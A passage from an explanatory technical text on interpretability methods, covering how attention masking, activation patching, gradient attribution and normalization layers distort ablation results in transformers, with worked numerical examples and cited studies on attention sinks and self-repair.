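As a criticism of the demand model, this is a claim that people don't behave as the formula predicts. Attention is different because softmax is the rule that the head actually computes. But the example does warn against assuming that a duplicate will fill the gap. Suppose three tokens have equal weight, and two of them carry the same value $b$ while the third carries $a$. The output is $\tfrac{1}{3}a + \tfrac{2}{3}b$. Masking one duplicate changes it to $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$, so the other duplicate makes up only half of the loss. (If every token appeared twice,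 the output would not change at all, an insensitivity to repetition that Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, try to remove with a different denominator.)

Proportional reallocation also holds only in the head and at the position where the researcher applies the mask, because later layers compute new scores from the changed residual stream. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes an early step of a model's written reasoning from attention and treats the result as pure renormalization. It acknowledges that the removal also changes the keys and values of the intermediate steps, but neglects this as a second-order effect.

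### A head that mostly reads the first token

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number, the amount the token would add to a logit at a weight of 1. The values are 0, 10 and 5, in the same order.

| Intervention | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Mask the first token | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 8.00 |
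| Zero the first token's value | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Mask the second token | 0.957, 0, 0.043 | 0.21 |
| Zero the second token's value | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.20 |

Masking the first token makes the output ten times larger, although that token contributed nothing to it. The whole change is spillover from renormalizing the other tokens' attention weights. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the first token carries important content. If the token's value were slightly above zero, setting that value to zero would have only a small effect, while masking the token would still make the output much larger.

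Masking the second token has almost the same effect as zeroing its value. Masking frees a weight of 0.06, and 0.057 of that goes to the first token, where it adds nothing to the output because the first token's value is zero. Without the first token, the weights would be 0.60 and 0.40 and the output would be 8. Masking the second token would then lower the output to 5, but zeroing its value would lower it to 2.

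An empty token with a large weight thus limits the spillover from masking any other token, but masking the empty token itself causes a very large spillover. Its counterpart in demand models is the outside option, which stands for buying nothing. If 90 percent of consumers buy nothing and one product disappears, nearly all of its customers switch to buying nothing, and the rival products gain little.

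### Attention sinks

Many heads in real models resemble this example. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions, regardless of the token's meaning. In language models it is usually the first token, which is often a special beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 94 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B give the first position more than 30 percent of their attention.

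The common explanation starts from the fixed total. A head may find nothing relevant at some position, but softmax does not allow it to set all its weights to zero. It can still produce almost no output by giving most of its weight to a token whose value is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that such a sink must have a small value. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, and its output has length at most $\delta$, then

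$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. The other tokens have too little weight between them to cancel a large value at the sink.

Peng and colleagues trace the choice of the first position to the fact that tokens can only attend backward. Every position can attend to the first one. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, whereas later positions average over several value vectors that partly cancel. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64. The MLP layers in the first two blocks amplify this difference until the first position has a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input, which makes it easy for heads in all later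 layers to detect.

Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of attention sink in vision transformers, which process images as a sequence of patches. The two kinds look identical in a map of attention weights. One has an unusually small value, less than a fifth of the normal length in DINOv2-G. The other has a value of ordinary length and adds the same vector to many positions at once, which they call broadcasting.

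They then intervened on both kinds and measured the change in the final layer. Zeroing the value of the nearly empty sinks made little difference, but removing the attention to them was disruptive, as in the worked example. Broadcasting sinks were sensitive to the loss of their value as well. Researchers therefore can't tell from a large attention weight which kind of sink they have, or what masking it will do.

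### Two cuts in a robot controller

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) made both cuts in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The part they studied starts from random noise and refines a plan of 50 actions over ten steps. Its input begins with a BOS token that looks like a typical sink. In layer 1, it receives 78 percent of the attention, but its value vector has a length of only 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

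The researchers cut the link to BOS in simulated household tasks, such as opening a drawer, and compared each modified run with an unmodified run that had the same starting point and noise.

| Cut | Mean change in the attention layer's output | Median change in the final actions | Successes in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 107 |
| Score masking | 5.67 | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value zeroing | 2.96 | 0.238 | 140 |

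Masking disturbed the attention layer almost twice as much as zeroing did, but it changed the final actions less than a sixth as much. The final change was smaller for masking in all 15 starting states tested. The later layers and refinement steps probably respond differently to the two disturbances, but the study does not trace how. The first column shows that the other tokens, with their extra weight, did not generally reproduce what BOS had contributed, since masking would then have barely changed the layer's output. The average excludes positions where BOS held practically all the weight, which are about half of the positions in layer 1.

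Unlike in the worked example, value zeroing was quite harmful here. A small value can still make a sizable contribution if its weight is large. In layer 1, weight times length is roughly 0.57 for BOS, compared with 0.15 for all the image tokens together. The BOS value also barely depends on what the robot sees, since swapping in the value from a different scene changed the actions by a median of only 0.003. It seems to work as a constant that later computations depend on, so removing it changes the actions.

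The robot did better without this constant, and the researchers do not know why. Zeroing raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and by 6.0 points in a second, where the gain was borderline statistically significant. Masking raised it by 3.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Zheng and colleagues also cut the links to the first and last of the 50 action tokens, which together receive only 5.4 percent of the attention among action tokens. Neither zeroing nor masking these links clearly changed the success rate, but zeroing moved the executed actions about twice as far as masking (0.021 compared with 0.011). A possible reason follows from the formulas. When a token's value resembles the average of the others, the reallocated weight replaces much of what the mask removes, so the two cuts can differ a lot in relative terms even for a token with little weight.

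Masking a sink changes the other weights less in models with weaker sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text. For each head and generation step, Wu and Summa identified the token that received the most attention. Even in the layer with the strongest sinks, that token received only about 9.5 percent of the attention on average, so masking it would multiply the other weights by about 1.1 at a position where it received that share. Across 553 prompts, masking it did not measurably change how well the images matched the text. Masking it did change the images, about six times as much as masking random tokens did. Interventions on the sinks' values led to the same conclusions.

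### Removing the sink or removing the head

A head's output can depend heavily on its attention sink even when the head contributes little to the model's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) ranked heads by the average share of attention they give to BOS and deleted those with the highest share. Deleting a head sets its output to zero, so no attention weight moves between tokens. In the worked example, deleting the head would lower the logit by 0.8, whereas masking the first token would raise it by 7.2.

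Deleting such heads one at a time barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Deleting many together also did limited damage to accuracy:

| Model | Share pruned | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 |

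But Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55, so not all of the deleted heads were idle. One possible reason, based on Fesser and colleagues' account, is that a head may use its sink for some inputs and do useful work on others, a difference that an average sink score would hide.

Peng and colleagues found that when BOS is left out of the prompt, the new first token in Llama-3.1-8B becomes the sink within two layers. The model's loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79, but because it still had a sink, this doesn't show what happens to Llama without one. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the sink depends on the BOS token itself, the share of heads with a strong sink fell from 87 to 2 percent, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Neither result can be used to predict the effect of score masking, because removing BOS changes the input from which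 the heads compute their scores, while masking leaves the other scores in the head unchanged.

### Where a patch lets weight move

Activation patching raises the same issue as ablation, because researchers can insert a value from another prompt at several places in a head, and only some of these places let the other tokens' weights change.

| What the researcher patches | What happens to the other tokens' weights in that head |
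|---|---|
| Query at the reading position | All weights can change, because every score changes |
| Key of one token | They all rise or all fall by the same factor |
| Whole row of attention weights | They take the values from the other run |
| Value of one token | They stay the same |
| Head output | They stay the same, but no longer affect the output |

Patching a key also rescales the attention weights of the other tokens. If the new key changes token $j$'s score by $\Delta$, every other weight is multiplied by $1/(1 - \alpha_j + \alpha_j e^{\Delta})$, where $\alpha_j$ is token $j$'s original weight. Lowering the score therefore raises the other weights, and raising it reduces them. Masking is the limit as $\Delta$ goes to minus infinity.

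What a patching experiment measures depends on where the patch is applied. Patching a value tests what a head moves from a token while the attention weights stay fixed. Patching a query or key tests what determines where the head attends, so the spillover is part of the effect being studied. *Represented Is Not Computed* replaces both a token's key and its value with those from another prompt, so the result combines the effect of the new content with the effect of any shift in weight toward or away from the other tokens.

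Patching the whole row is also harder to interpret when sinks are present. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a study of how models acquire abilities during training, combines a head's attention weights from a later stage with the values from an earlier stage. Many of the heads with the largest effects were sink heads, in which every position attends to the first token. Such a patch can have a large effect by moving weight away from all the other tokens, even if the head has not learned to find any particular one.

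An ablation can also redirect attention to a sink, such as the BOS token. *KnockOutAttentionHeads*, a tool in the neural network editing library Penzai, disables a head by moving all its attention to BOS after the softmax. The weights still sum to one, and the head's output is close to what it often produces when inactive. According to the documentation, the method may work less well for heads that never attend to BOS.

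### Estimating cuts from gradients

Testing every link with its own run takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching, or AtP, multiplies the difference between the original and replacement activations by the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The method assumes that the output responds to a large change at the same rate as to a tiny one.

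Softmax violates this assumption when it saturates, meaning that a weight is close to 0 or 1. With the other scores held fixed, the slope of a token's weight with respect to its own score is $\alpha_j(1 - \alpha_j)$, which is nearly zero at both ends. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.999 and a patch lowers its score by 10. The weight falls to about 0.04, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.01, so AtP misses nearly all of the patch's large effect.

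Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this happens in practice. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for the country of a city, AtP gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects when the researchers patched them individually. In many of these cases the patch had changed an attention weight substantially. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, takes the exact change in the weights, and uses the gradient only from that point on. If $\alpha^{\text{patch}}$ is the recomputed row of weights and $y$ the output, the estimate for a query is

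$$\sum_k \left(\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} - \alpha_k\right) \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_k}.$$

The sum covers all the tokens the head reads, so it includes the spillover onto tokens whose keys did not change. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes and recovered many of the effects that had been missed. It still uses a linear approximation for everything after the softmax.

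WISH applies a similar idea to masking, where the exact change in the weights is known in advance. Wahba and colleagues wanted to find the heads through which an image influences each word that a model writes. Let $G_k$ be the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the weight on token $k$, and let $\bar G = \sum_k \alpha_k G_k$ be the weighted average over all tokens. The estimated drop in the logit from masking a set of tokens $R$ is

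$$\frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j}.$$

Subtracting $\bar G$ accounts for the gain to the other tokens, and the denominator for the size of the renormalization. In the worked example, where the gradients equal the values, $\bar G$ is 0.8. The formula gives $0.9 \times (0 - 0.8)/0.1 = -7.2$ for masking the first token, which matches the size of the observed rise from 0.8 to 8. Without the denominator, the estimate would be ten times too small.

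WISH scores each head by the estimated effect of masking only the image tokens that support the word. In each of six models, the median rank correlation between these scores and exact recalculations was at least 0.999. This comparison uses the logit read off at the head's own layer, so it doesn't test how later layers respond.

Wahba and colleagues separately tested the effect on the final output by blocking the heads WISH ranked highest from attending to the image. On one set of photographs, this lowered the log-probability of the target word by 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model, which is a 19 to 59 percent drop in its probability. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04. Blocking the heads that attend most to the image had, on average, at most 37 percent of the effect of blocking those chosen by WISH.

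## How does LayerNorm spread one component's removal to all the others?

Rushing and Nanda found that removing attention heads from the last layer of Pythia-1B often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the heads had been contributing to it. Later components could not have compensated for the loss. In the Pythia models, a family of open language models, a layer's heads and MLP take the same residual stream as input, so only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding use a last-layer head's output. The difference comes from the normalization factor, which changes when a head is removed and rescales everything else in the stream.

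### An identity for the last layer

Suppose an ablation changes a last-layer head's output by $\Delta C$. The final stream goes from $r$ to $r + \Delta C$, and the normalization factor from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\mathrm{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta C)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta D\right), \qquad \Delta D = \frac{w \cdot \Delta C}{S} .$$

Here $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the old factor. Subtracting the old logit gives the identity that Rushing and Nanda derive:

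$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

The first term rescales the whole original logit, to which every component contributes. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, slightly rescaled. The first term can easily be as large as the second, because the correct token's logit is usually much larger than any one head's contribution to it.

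Adding 5 to every logit would enlarge the first term without changing any probability, so Rushing and Nanda shift the logits at each position to average zero. A logit of 12 then means 12 above the average across tokens.

Suppose the logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.30, and the ablation removes all of it. If $S$ is 20 and $S'$ is 19.6, then $S/S'$ is 1.0204. The first term adds 0.245 and the second subtracts 0.306, so the logit falls by only 0.06, a fifth of the head's direct effect. The other components together contributed 11.70 before the ablation and 11.94 after it, although their outputs did not change.

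The result is very sensitive to the new factor:

| $S'$ | $S/S'$ | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 | 0.990 | −0.42 |
| 20.0 | 1.000 | −0.30 |
| 19.8 | 1.010 | −0.18 |
| 19.6 | 1.020 | −0.06 |
| 19.5 | 1.026 | 0 |
| 19.4 | 1.031 | +0.06 |

The head supplied 2.5 percent of the logit (0.30 out of 12), so removing it has no measured effect if this also shortens the stream by 2.5 percent. If the stream shortens by more than that, the logit rises, and a helpful head looks harmful. A head that contributes nothing to the token's logit can look harmful too. With $\Delta D = 0$ and $S' = 19.6$, removing it raises the logit by 0.24.

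### Logit differences

For two tokens $a$ and $b$, subtracting one identity from the other gives

$$\Delta(\mathrm{logit}_a - \mathrm{logit}_b) = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\mathrm{logit}_a - \mathrm{logit}_b) + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\Delta D_a - \Delta D_b) .$$

The normalization factor multiplies both logits, so its spillover is proportional to the difference between them. At a ratio of 1.02, a difference of 10 grows by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider this a nontrivial fraction of a head's direct effect, which rarely reaches 4. GPT-2 small's average difference on the indirect-object task is 3.56, and the same ratio adds 0.07 to it.

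The spillover is zero when the two logits are equal, because multiplying equal numbers by the same factor leaves them equal. The ablation then gives the head's own contribution times $S/S'$, which is 2 percent too large in the example. The distortion is largest on prompts where one answer's logit is much higher than the other's.

### When removal shortens the stream

Let $c$ be the output of the component that the experimenter sets to zero, and $r$ the full stream, both centered if the model uses LayerNorm. The new squared length is

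$$|r - c|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r \cdot c + |c|^2 .$$

This is smaller than $|r|^2$ exactly when $r \cdot c > |c|^2/2$. (For any other replacement $c'$, the same condition holds with $c - c'$ in place of $c$.)

The condition is easier to meet than it looks, because $r$ already contains $c$. If $q = r - c$ is the rest of the stream, the condition becomes $q \cdot c > -|c|^2/2$. Removing a component that is unrelated to the rest, with $q \cdot c = 0$, therefore still shortens the stream. Removal lengthens the stream only if $q \cdot c < -|c|^2/2$, which requires the component to have been canceling part of what the others wrote, as the output (−3, 0) partly canceled (6, 0) in the earlier example.

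Removing a component unrelated to the rest of the stream has little effect on the stream's length, though. If the component is a tenth as long as the stream, removing it shortens the stream by only 0.5 percent. To produce the 2 percent change in the worked example, a component of that size needs a cosine of about 0.25 with the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components often do agree to some extent, especially where a head strongly favors the right token, because other components probably favor it too.

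Whether an ablation understates or overstates a component's contribution depends on the direction in which the length changes and on what the component was doing to the logit. For a positive logit, there are four cases:

| | Removal shortens the stream | Removal lengthens the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component raises the logit | Measured drop is too small, or becomes a rise | Measured drop is too large |
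| Component lowers the logit | Measured rise is too large | Measured rise is too small, or becomes a drop |

The typical error, shown in the upper left, is to underestimate the importance of a component that is aligned with the rest of the stream and supports the right answer.

For a component that is short compared with the stream, the identity simplifies to

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} \approx -\frac{w \cdot c_\perp}{S}, \qquad c_\perp = c - \frac{r \cdot c}{|r|^2}\, r .$$

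The vector $c_\perp$ is the part of the component's output perpendicular to the stream. The parallel part only lengthens the stream, which normalization undoes. Ablating a small component therefore measures how much the component turned the stream toward the token, whereas the direct effect also includes the parallel part.

The approximate effects of all the components add up to zero, while their direct effects add up to the whole logit. An approximate effect depends only on the part of a component's output at right angles to $r$, and the outputs add up to $r$ itself, which has no such part. Doubling every component's output would leave every logit unchanged. The effects of real ablations don't add up to exactly zero, because some components are large and removing them is not a small change.

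### Measurements in Pythia and other models

Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, using a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the Llama models. For each head, they recorded its direct effect on the correct next token's logit, replaced its output with what it produces on unrelated text, and measured the token's new logit.

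A head tends to matter on only a few tokens. Each head's results were therefore averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to measure compensation for something the head was actually doing. On these tokens, removing head 11.2 of Pythia-160M reduced the normalization factor 90.66 percent of the time, and even more often with zero or mean ablation. The sign reversal in the worked example also occurs in practice. Zeroing another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

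For heads in earlier layers, other components can respond as well. Rushing and Nanda split the compensation as follows:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} - \Delta D_{\text{head}} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta D_h + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta D_m + \text{LayerNorm's share} .$$

They measured the left side and the two sums, calculating all direct effects at the original normalization factor, and attributed the remainder to LayerNorm. The remainder covers the rescaling of both the existing logit and every change that the later components made.

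A separate comparison supports the attribution. When a head was ablated and the outputs of all later components were frozen, letting the final normalization factor change recovered a significant amount of the logit compared with freezing that factor too.

### What the 30 percent means

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They describe this as rough evidence that the mechanism exists, and there are good reasons not to use the estimate as a correction factor.

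The main difficulty is dividing by a direct effect that can be close to zero. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and LayerNorm adds 0.24, the ratio is 2,400 percent, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. For example, token values of −50, 20 and 400 percent average 123 percent, but capping changes them to 0, 20 and 100, which average 40 percent. This hides the cases where LayerNorm made the loss worse, as well as how far it overshot in others.

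An average of 30 percent could come from LayerNorm offsetting 30 percent of the direct effect on every token, or from it offsetting all of the effect on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that their figure may partly reflect the second pattern, because LayerNorm's contribution often exceeds the head's entire direct effect. Under that pattern, dividing every measured effect by 0.7 would give the wrong result on every token.

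The percentage probably also depends on which tokens are sampled. This sample contains tokens where the head strongly supports the right answer, which is where its output aligns most with the stream. On ordinary tokens, removing the head should shrink the stream less, but the head's direct effect is also smaller, so the percentage could be higher or lower.

The paper is also somewhat unclear about what the 30 percent is a share of. The appendix that describes the calculation divides by the head's direct effect, but elsewhere the paper attributes around 30 percent of self-repair to LayerNorm. In the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30 percent of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the self-repair, while 30 percent of the self-repair would be only 0.09. The calculation supports reading the figure as a share of the direct effect.

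In Chinchilla, by comparison, patching a single component usually changed the final normalization factor very little. This need not contradict the Pythia results, because Chinchilla is far larger and each of its heads is a smaller part of the stream. A small change in the factor can still matter if the logit is large. For example, a 1 percent change moves a logit of 20 by 0.2.

### Features that share a factor inside the model

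The normalization before each block (an attention layer or an MLP) also causes spillovers, because removing an early component rescales what many later components read. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) analyzes how this affects attention heads that need only part of the information in the residual stream.

Suppose a token's vector is the sum of a part that encodes its position and a part that encodes which word it is. A head that looks for the previous token needs only the position. It can use a matrix to pick that part out, but the block's normalization has already divided the vector by its full length, so the head receives

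$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{|x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{word}}|} .$$

If the position part has length 3 and the word part has length 4, at right angles to each other, the full length is 5 and the head reads a position signal of 0.60. If another word's part has length 1, the full length is about 3.16 and the signal is 0.95. The head's input therefore varies with the word, when it should depend only on position.

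Menary and colleagues prove that this interference disappears only if each feature has a fixed length, so that its possible values lie on a sphere, and the spheres are at right angles to one another. The full vector then has the same length for every combination of features. In a small model they trained to do addition, 90 percent of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within about 20 percent of the median.

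Ablation can still disturb a model that has learned this arrangement perfectly. Its features keep their lengths on ordinary inputs, but deleting the word feature reduces its length from 4 to 0. The position signal then rises from 0.60 to 1, although the experimenter did not touch it.

Rescaling a query multiplies all of a head's scores by the same number, which makes its attention sharper or flatter but keeps the order of the tokens. Rescaling individual keys can change the order. If two tokens have scores of 60 and 55, nearly all the attention goes to the first. Lengthening the second token's key by 10 percent raises its score to 60.5, so the second token now gets most of the attention. Menary and colleagues call this kind of switch "circuit collapse".

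Adding 11 percent random noise to the lengths of queries and keys in the addition model made 1 percent of the attention patterns that had focused on a single token switch to a different one. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at 7.5 and 5.5 percent noise, so focused attention was fairly robust to small changes in length. Accuracy was more fragile, dropping by about 10 percent when every layer's queries, keys and values received just 1 percent noise. Heads with spread-out attention seemed to cause most of this drop.

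Menary and colleagues simulated interference rather than observing features disturb one another in normal operation. Their noise was also independent across heads and layers, whereas an ablation changes lengths systematically. If ablating one head shortened a stream by 2 percent, it would probably make few focused heads in a model like theirs switch to another token, but it could slightly shift the attention of many diffuse heads.

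In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) give evidence that language models rely on key lengths. They swapped key lengths between different texts in a model with 190 million parameters, keeping every key's direction, and the loss rose by 0.188. In an otherwise similar model that normalizes its queries and keys, the loss rose by only 0.00012, because the keys differed little in length.

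### Which components share a factor in current models

Where a model normalizes determines which of its components affect each other. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) says the modern standard in language models is to normalize only each block's input, but several recent families don't follow it. Most of them use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), and the identity holds for RMSNorm in the same way.

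| What the model normalizes | Examples | What shares one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Input of each block | Llama 3, Qwen 3, Qwen3.5-4B | Everything the block reads at a position |
| Output of each block | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | All heads in an attention layer |
| Input and output of each block | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | Everything the block reads and, separately, all heads in an attention layer |
| Queries and keys, head by head | Qwen 3, Gemma 3 | The entries of one head's query, or of one key |
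| Queries and keys, across the layer | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | All heads' queries in a layer and, separately, all their keys |

In all of these designs, the final normalization adds one more factor that every component shares.

The Gemma family changed course after its first generation. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma 1 normalizes only the inputs of blocks, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalize outputs as well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, named this arrangement and counted OLMo 2 as another example. But the formula that Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, give for OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs *instead of* the inputs:

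$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)) .$$

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares Llama's reference code with reference code that shows the same move from input to output. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists this design for OLMo 3.

Normalizing an attention layer's output creates a spillover that Llama doesn't have. A model that does this adds up the outputs of all the heads in the layer, then divides the sum by its size. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes this out for Gemma 2, where a single factor divides every head's contribution. Removing one head changes that factor, which rescales the other heads' contributions before any later component has responded. Halving an MLP's raw output would change almost nothing, because the MLP is the only component in its block and the normalization restores its output's size.

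Overlooking the normalization factor can cause large errors even when nothing is ablated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) split the output of attention layers in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct into contributions from individual heads. These contributions added up to 3.05 times the correct total when the output normalization was left out, and 0.9999 times when it was included. Llama-3.1 didn't need this correction. The correction is exact for the original run, but removing a head changes the factor, so the corrected contributions still don't predict the result of an ablation.

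QK-norm, which normalizes queries and keys, has a different effect. Designers add it to keep attention scores from growing too large in training. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) found in *Cracks in the Foundation* that training consistently failed when they normalized block outputs without also using QK-norm, which helps explain why OLMo has both.

In Qwen 3, which adds QK-norm to a Llama-like design, a block's input normalization divides the stream by $S$, and a matrix then turns the result into a query. QK-norm divides that query by its own size:

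$$\frac{W_Q\, x / S}{\mathrm{RMS}(W_Q\, x / S)} = \frac{W_Q\, x}{\mathrm{RMS}(W_Q\, x)} .$$

The factor $S$ cancels, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the same happens for keys. Here $x$ already includes the gain of the input normalization. If removing a component only rescales the rest of the stream, the head's attention weights in that layer stay the same. The values still carry the factor, so what the head copies does change in size. Features that affect the head's query also share the query's own factor, but features that affect neither its query nor its keys no longer interfere with its scores. Menary and colleagues expected this advantage from normalizing after the matrices. They also normalized the values, and their addition model did about as well on familiar problems but worse on unfamiliar ones.

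QK-norm isolates heads from each other only if each head has its own normalization factor. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes this as the common implementation, and Bertsch and colleagues report it for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 instead calculate one factor from the queries of all the heads in a layer, and another from their keys. In these models, patching one head's query before normalization therefore rescales the queries of all the other heads in the layer, while patching it after normalization does not.

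The design also affects which components can change the final factor. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) describe streams that grow by orders of magnitude from the first layer to the last, which gives late components most of the influence on the final length. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth if only the components' inputs are normalized, but roughly linearly if their outputs are normalized too.

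Suppose a model has 48 blocks with unrelated outputs. If each block adds 10 percent to the stream's squared length, removing the last block shortens the final stream by about 5 percent, while removing the first has almost no direct effect on its length. If every block instead adds the same amount of squared length, removing any one of them shortens the final stream by about 1 percent. Spillovers through the final normalization factor should therefore be concentrated in the late layers of a model like Llama and spread more evenly in one like Gemma, although the learned gains on Gemma's outputs can make some blocks contribute much more than others.

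## How much compensation comes from later components rather than normalization?

When an experimenter ablates a head before the last layer, later heads and MLP layers can compensate, and so can normalization. Some of these later components replace the head's missing contribution, and others stop canceling it. On the tasks where researchers have separated these responses from the final normalization's rescaling, the later components account for most of the compensation.

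### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Some of the eight Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small were already active before the ablation that revealed them. Wang and colleagues found that four already behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the subject. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

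McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token's logit, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

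Late MLP layers responded differently, lowering the top token's logit less after the ablation than they had in the unmodified model. For ablations in the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues held the final normalization factor fixed when they calculated each layer's contribution, so this figure should reflect changes in the layers' outputs. Rescaling inside the model may still have contributed to those changes.

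An ablation's total effect doesn't show whether a later component replaced the missing contribution or had been canceling it and stopped. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ comes from an early component and $f$ from a later one. If $f$ always equals $-x$, the output is zero whether or not $x$ is present. If $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact but supplies the same amount when $x$ is missing, the output is also unchanged. Telling these cases apart requires measuring $f$ itself.

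### Components that stop canceling

Copy suppression is the best understood case of cancellation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced it in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Movers. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
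3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

If an experimenter removes the components that predicted the repeated token, the head has nothing to suppress. Ablating the Name Movers on the indirect-object task therefore weakens the Negative Name Movers' suppression. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair among later heads to the two Negative Name Movers. Most of the rest came from heads that began to support the correct name but had not opposed it before.

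Rushing and Nanda call the general pattern anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Zeroing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ rather than by the early component's direct effect of $x$. The difference of $0.7x$ counts as self-repair even though no component has replaced the lost contribution.

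In MLP layers, a few neurons can produce much of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama-7B on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, then measured the response of each of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. On more than 40 percent of those tokens, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differ from text to text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest responses on more than 16 percent of tokens. Researchers therefore cannot correct for anti-erasure with a fixed list of neurons.

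### Splitting the compensation

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the compensation on the indirect-object task into three parts:

$$D - H = R + B + N .$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ is the actual drop in the logit difference. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. They calculate every contribution with the original normalization factor, so $R$ and $B$ exclude the final rescaling.

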